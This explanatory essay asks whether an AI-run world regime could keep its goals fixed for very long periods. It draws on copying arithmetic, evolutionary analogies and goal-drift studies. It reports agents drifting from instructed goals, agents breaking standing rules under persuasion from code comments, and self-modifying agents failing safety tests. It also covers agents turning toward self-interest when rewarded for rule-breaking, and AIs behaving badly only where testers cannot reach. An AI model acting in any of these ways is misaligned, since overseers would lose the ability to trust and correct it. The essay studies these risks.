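Computers store information as 0s and 1s, and damage can flip one into the other. Suppose each digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, which is far worse than real hardware. The regime keeps three copies, compares them once a year, and resets any copy that disagrees with the other two. The repair fails only if at least two copies of the same digit flip in the same year. The chance of exactly two or all three flipping is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance of failure is about 1 in 100 million.

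The same method works for an entire AI. If a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each uses eight digits, the model takes up 8 trillion digits. Over a million years, those digits would have about 8 × 10¹⁸ occasions to fail. With 17 copies, the chance that even one digit ends up wrong is about 1 in 5,000.

The copies protect the goal only if someone keeps comparing and repairing them. After 1,000 years without repairs, about 43% of the digits in every copy would be wrong, and a vote among them would be nearly useless. The errors must also be independent, since a fire could destroy every copy in one building. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread the copies around the world.

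No lineage copies its DNA as accurately as a computer can copy data. If the two living coelacanth species separated 35 million years ago, each lineage has changed about half a million of its nearly 3 billion DNA letters every million years. Copying alone could preserve a goal stored digitally, but selection has probably been needed to preserve the coelacanth's skeleton.

Perfect copying would stop a lineage from adapting, but an AI regime could still get new methods from learning and design. Exact copying would also protect the regime from evolving computer viruses. Finnveden and colleagues point out that something like a computer virus could arise without a designer, but it could evolve as natural viruses do only if copying errors kept producing new versions.

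### Applying a goal to something new

A perfectly preserved goal can still be ambiguous. Suppose the founders give every citizen one vote, and people later learn to copy their minds into computers. The rule does not settle whether each copy gets a vote, and the regime could decide either way without changing the stored rule.

Finnveden and colleagues would therefore store the goal by preserving an AI that understands it. The founders would first discuss many difficult cases with the AI. Whenever a new dilemma arose, the institution would ask a fresh copy to judge it, because that copy would have had no chance to drift. It could also start several copies, give them the facts in different orders and let them discuss their answers. It would reset its ordinary AIs often, and have less experienced copies supervise those that needed long experience. MacAskill describes much the same scheme for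 enforcing a constitution, and compares it to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Error correction cannot stop changes that come from an AI learning correctly. If its goals are intertwined with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new experience might shift them. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a very cautious institution could avoid any line of thought that made its judges disagree. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technology. That would keep its surroundings nearly constant, but the institution might never develop the means to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

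A more immediate weakness of the fresh copy is that it learns about the present only from what later AIs tell it, so its judgment could be sound while its information is slanted. This could happen without any deceit. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI that loses detail each time it summarises its own summaries, though this is a conceptual illustration, not a measurement. The paper proposes regularly comparing the summaries with a log that the AI cannot alter.

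### Measurements of goal drift

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions, keep to a goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions told an agent, for example, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pressed it to seek profits, without ordering it to. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable companies without this pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2.

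When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 for a low-emissions goal and between 0.51 and 0.93 for a profit goal. With more forceful instructions, the models drifted much less, and the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), roughly the length of a novel.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which hardly drifted in 30 rounds. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that does drift, play the first 30 rounds, and then had each newer model continue from its record for ten more. Two models that had kept to the goal on their own now moved further from it. Others seemed to recognise the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the different versions of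 the investment test. Most models did recover in a simulated emergency room, where the task was simpler.

A fresh copy of the regime's original AI would be in a similar position, since it would have to work from a record its successors had written. The comparison is loose, because the tested agents knew their goal only from their instructions, while the regime's founders could train the goal into the AI.

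That difference seems to matter. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), programming agents had to follow a standing rule that sometimes conflicted with values they had probably acquired in training. Under one rule, they had to put speed ahead of security checks, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. By the ninth of twelve tasks, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule every time. When the rule favoured security and the comments contained arguments for speed, it hardly drifted. The study covers only three models, and one of them drifted away from privacy instead.

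On this evidence, trained values can outlast written rules, so a regime would do better to train its constitution into its AI. Doing so would also preserve any mistakes made in training. And anyone who can write something the AI reads, such as a comment in its code, might be able to use its trained values to make it disobey orders.

Agents can also change through their own experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that several models behaved unsafely in a test only when they could consult memories of past tasks. In one setting, particular incidents seemed to trigger an abrupt change. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that began by following the rules and shifted towards self-interest as they were repeatedly rewarded for breaking them. Such strategies could also spread between agents by imitation, which would matter to a regime run by millions of AIs.

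### Fixed ends and changing means

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether an AI can change its methods and keep its aims. The agents were personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools, while the underlying model stayed the same. They first did ordinary tasks, none of which asked for anything unsafe. *SEABench* then stopped the rewriting and compared each agent with a twin that had never rewritten itself. In all but one comparison, the rewritten agents completed more tasks than their twins, but they also failed safety tests that the twins passed. For instance, an assistant that has learned to gather someone's medical and insurance records before a doctor's appointment might also gather them when an employer asks.

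Das and colleagues searched for failures, adjusting the tasks until they found some, so their results do not show how often such failures occur. The results do show that how an agent behaves can change while its underlying model stays the same, so preserving the model is not enough to preserve what the agent does.

A regime would have to check each new method against its original goals. In the experiment, the unchanged twin made this check possible, and Das and colleagues could also catch many failures by reading the agents' written reasoning. Suppose a regime revises its methods every day, and one revision in a million changes its effective goals without anyone noticing. In 2,500 years it would make about 913,000 revisions, with a 40% chance that none of them changed its goals. If comparison with the original AI caught 99% of these goal-changing revisions, that chance would rise to 99%.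 But over a million years, it would be under 3% even with the check.

So a regime that kept its ends fixed while changing its means could escape Miller's dilemma for a few thousand years, if its checks are that good. To last much longer, it would need better checks or fewer revisions, and fewer revisions would make it more like the rigid ruler that Miller thought would be brittle.

Animal lineages have kept the same core processes while their bodies changed. A mutation that damages one of these processes usually kills its carrier, so selection removes it. But an AI whose goals had shifted slightly might work as well as before, so the shift would remain unless someone looked for it.

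### Does a regime get safer as it ages?

MacAskill argues that a regime would not need complete stability at the start. A world government might secure itself for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how the risk changes. If each period carries a 5% chance of failure, the regime has a 66% chance of lasting through eight periods, or about 2,550 years, and a 42% chance of lasting through 17, or about 1.3 million years. Its chance of lasting forever is zero. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with every period, the regime has about a 90% chance of never failing.

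Judging by the model of Tikhonov and colleagues, marine genera seem not to have become more resistant to extinction as they aged. This fossil evidence is a reason to doubt that age alone would make an AI regime more secure. But it is weak evidence about what deliberate planning could do, because a genus cannot study its own weaknesses and redesign itself.

MacAskill lists immortality among the developments that could make values last, but it may matter less than it seems. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when Finnveden and colleagues cited it, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators lose power for reasons that a cure for ageing would not remove.

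### Ruling without rivals

Rivals are dangerous to a state, but they also reveal its mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues give two examples. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Bryan Caplan has argued that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously "richer and happier". A world regime would have no foreign fleets or richer neighbours to learn from. MacAskill adds that a global dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument.

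The economist Robin Hanson has argued that large, complex systems rot. As programmers patch a big piece of software, later patches come to depend on earlier ones, so each change is harder than the last, until it is easier to start again. Hanson sees the same thing in large organisations. Competition usually limits the damage because younger firms and states replace the old ones, but a world government would have no rival ready to replace it. Holden Karnofsky, who expects that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, calls this one of the weakest points of his argument on his blog, Cold Takes, and notes that Hanson had criticised him for it on the blog Overcoming Bias.

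Exact copying would not prevent this kind of rot, because each patch is a deliberate change that the computer stores correctly. Hanson's evidence comes from human-written software and human-run organisations, so it applies to an AI regime only by analogy. An AI might be able to rewrite its software from scratch easily, but it would then have to check that the new version had the same goals.

Finnveden and colleagues propose using tests as a substitute for rivals. The regime could simulate rebellions and crises, have AIs try to break copies of themselves, and inspect the AIs' internal workings. These tests could catch many errors that a rival would otherwise exploit. But the researchers accept that testers cannot create every situation, such as one that unfolds over a very long time. An AI could behave badly only when it recognised a situation that testers could not have created. Testers that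 share the regime's design may also share its blind spots, whereas a foreign enemy has a strong incentive to look for them.

A regime that removed its rivals would therefore lose a test that its own tests could only partly replace. This might not matter for a long time, because no rival would be there to exploit its errors. Frank's paradox of robustness suggests that its defences might also decay while nothing tested them. The errors would become dangerous when something unexpected happened, much as the tuatara did well on the mainland until rats came.

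### Living fossils and advanced AI

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, claims that machines able to upgrade themselves would be subject to the same evolutionary laws as living things. It imagines two countries run by AI. One devotes itself to its people's pleasures, while the other concentrates on resources and technology, grows stronger and may take over the first. Like the LessWrong reader's objection to MacAskill, this argument depends on there being rivals.

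Klotz (2026), *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, compares horseshoe crabs, cyanobacteria and other long-lasting groups with humans and AGI. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its own species' existence, and that even an AGI with the right goals would have the same problem.

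The comparison is uneven because it sets one young species against a group of many species. It also considers only surviving lineages, although most lineages without general intelligence have died out. The claim that intelligence creates new dangers does not depend on this comparison, and the invention of nuclear weapons is some evidence for that claim.

Klotz argues that general intelligence is advantageous where conditions change quickly but wasteful where they are stable. He writes about species and AGI, not regimes, but the point can be extended to them by analogy. A regime that halted all change would rarely need its AI's intelligence, and could learn only in an emergency whether it still worked.

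### Comparing the conditions

The table compares conditions that have mattered for long-lived lineages with those an entrenched AI regime might face if it ruled the whole world.

| Condition | In long-lived lineages | In an entrenched AI regime | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | Imperfect, though gars change unusually slowly | Has it for stored goals, but may lack it for how AIs apply them | Very sure about storage, unsure about application |
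| Rivals | Often weak, or unable to reach the lineage's refuge | Has none, because it has defeated or absorbed them | Sure by definition, but unsure that any regime could get there |
| Enemies | Few, or ones that the lineage can tolerate | Replaces escape with surveillance and testing | Unsure, especially about hacking and its own AIs |
| Surroundings | Sometimes constant, but many lineages lasted in changeable places | Partly has constancy, since it could halt new technology but not every natural disaster | Fairly sure it could survive ordinary disasters, unsure what halting technology would do |
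| Independent populations | Usually several, which can die out separately | Lacks them, because its copies share one goal and one design | Fairly sure |
| Breadth of tolerance | Wide in horseshoe crabs, narrower in the tuatara | Replaces bodily tolerance with the ability to learn new methods | Unsure, since no AI has run anything for even a century |

Whether a regime could control its enemies depends partly on the cost of surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could assign one AI to watch each person. They estimate that renting as much computing power as a human brain probably uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person all year would have cost about $88,000, several times the world's average income. But they note that the price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade, and they expect AGI to make the world far richer. MacAskill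 thinks surveillance might not be necessary, because a regime could design its future subjects to support it. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about threats to the regime's power is computer security, since one hack might cause worldwide damage when power is so centralised.

The risk from natural disasters is easier to estimate. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for the risk that one destroys humanity or causes a collapse from which it never recovers. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. They expect an AI regime to do much better, because it could use nuclear power or stored energy if dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked the Sun for years.

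The lack of independent populations is the hardest gap to fill. Seventeen copies of a goal protect it against separate accidents, but all seventeen would contain any flaw in the goal itself. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could eventually settle other solar systems, with each colony carrying the same stored goal and a procedure agreed in advance for resolving differences. This would protect the regime against the loss of a planet, but the colonies would still share the same flaw. If they were free to change their goals, some might lose the flaw, but the regime would no longer be the same everywhere.
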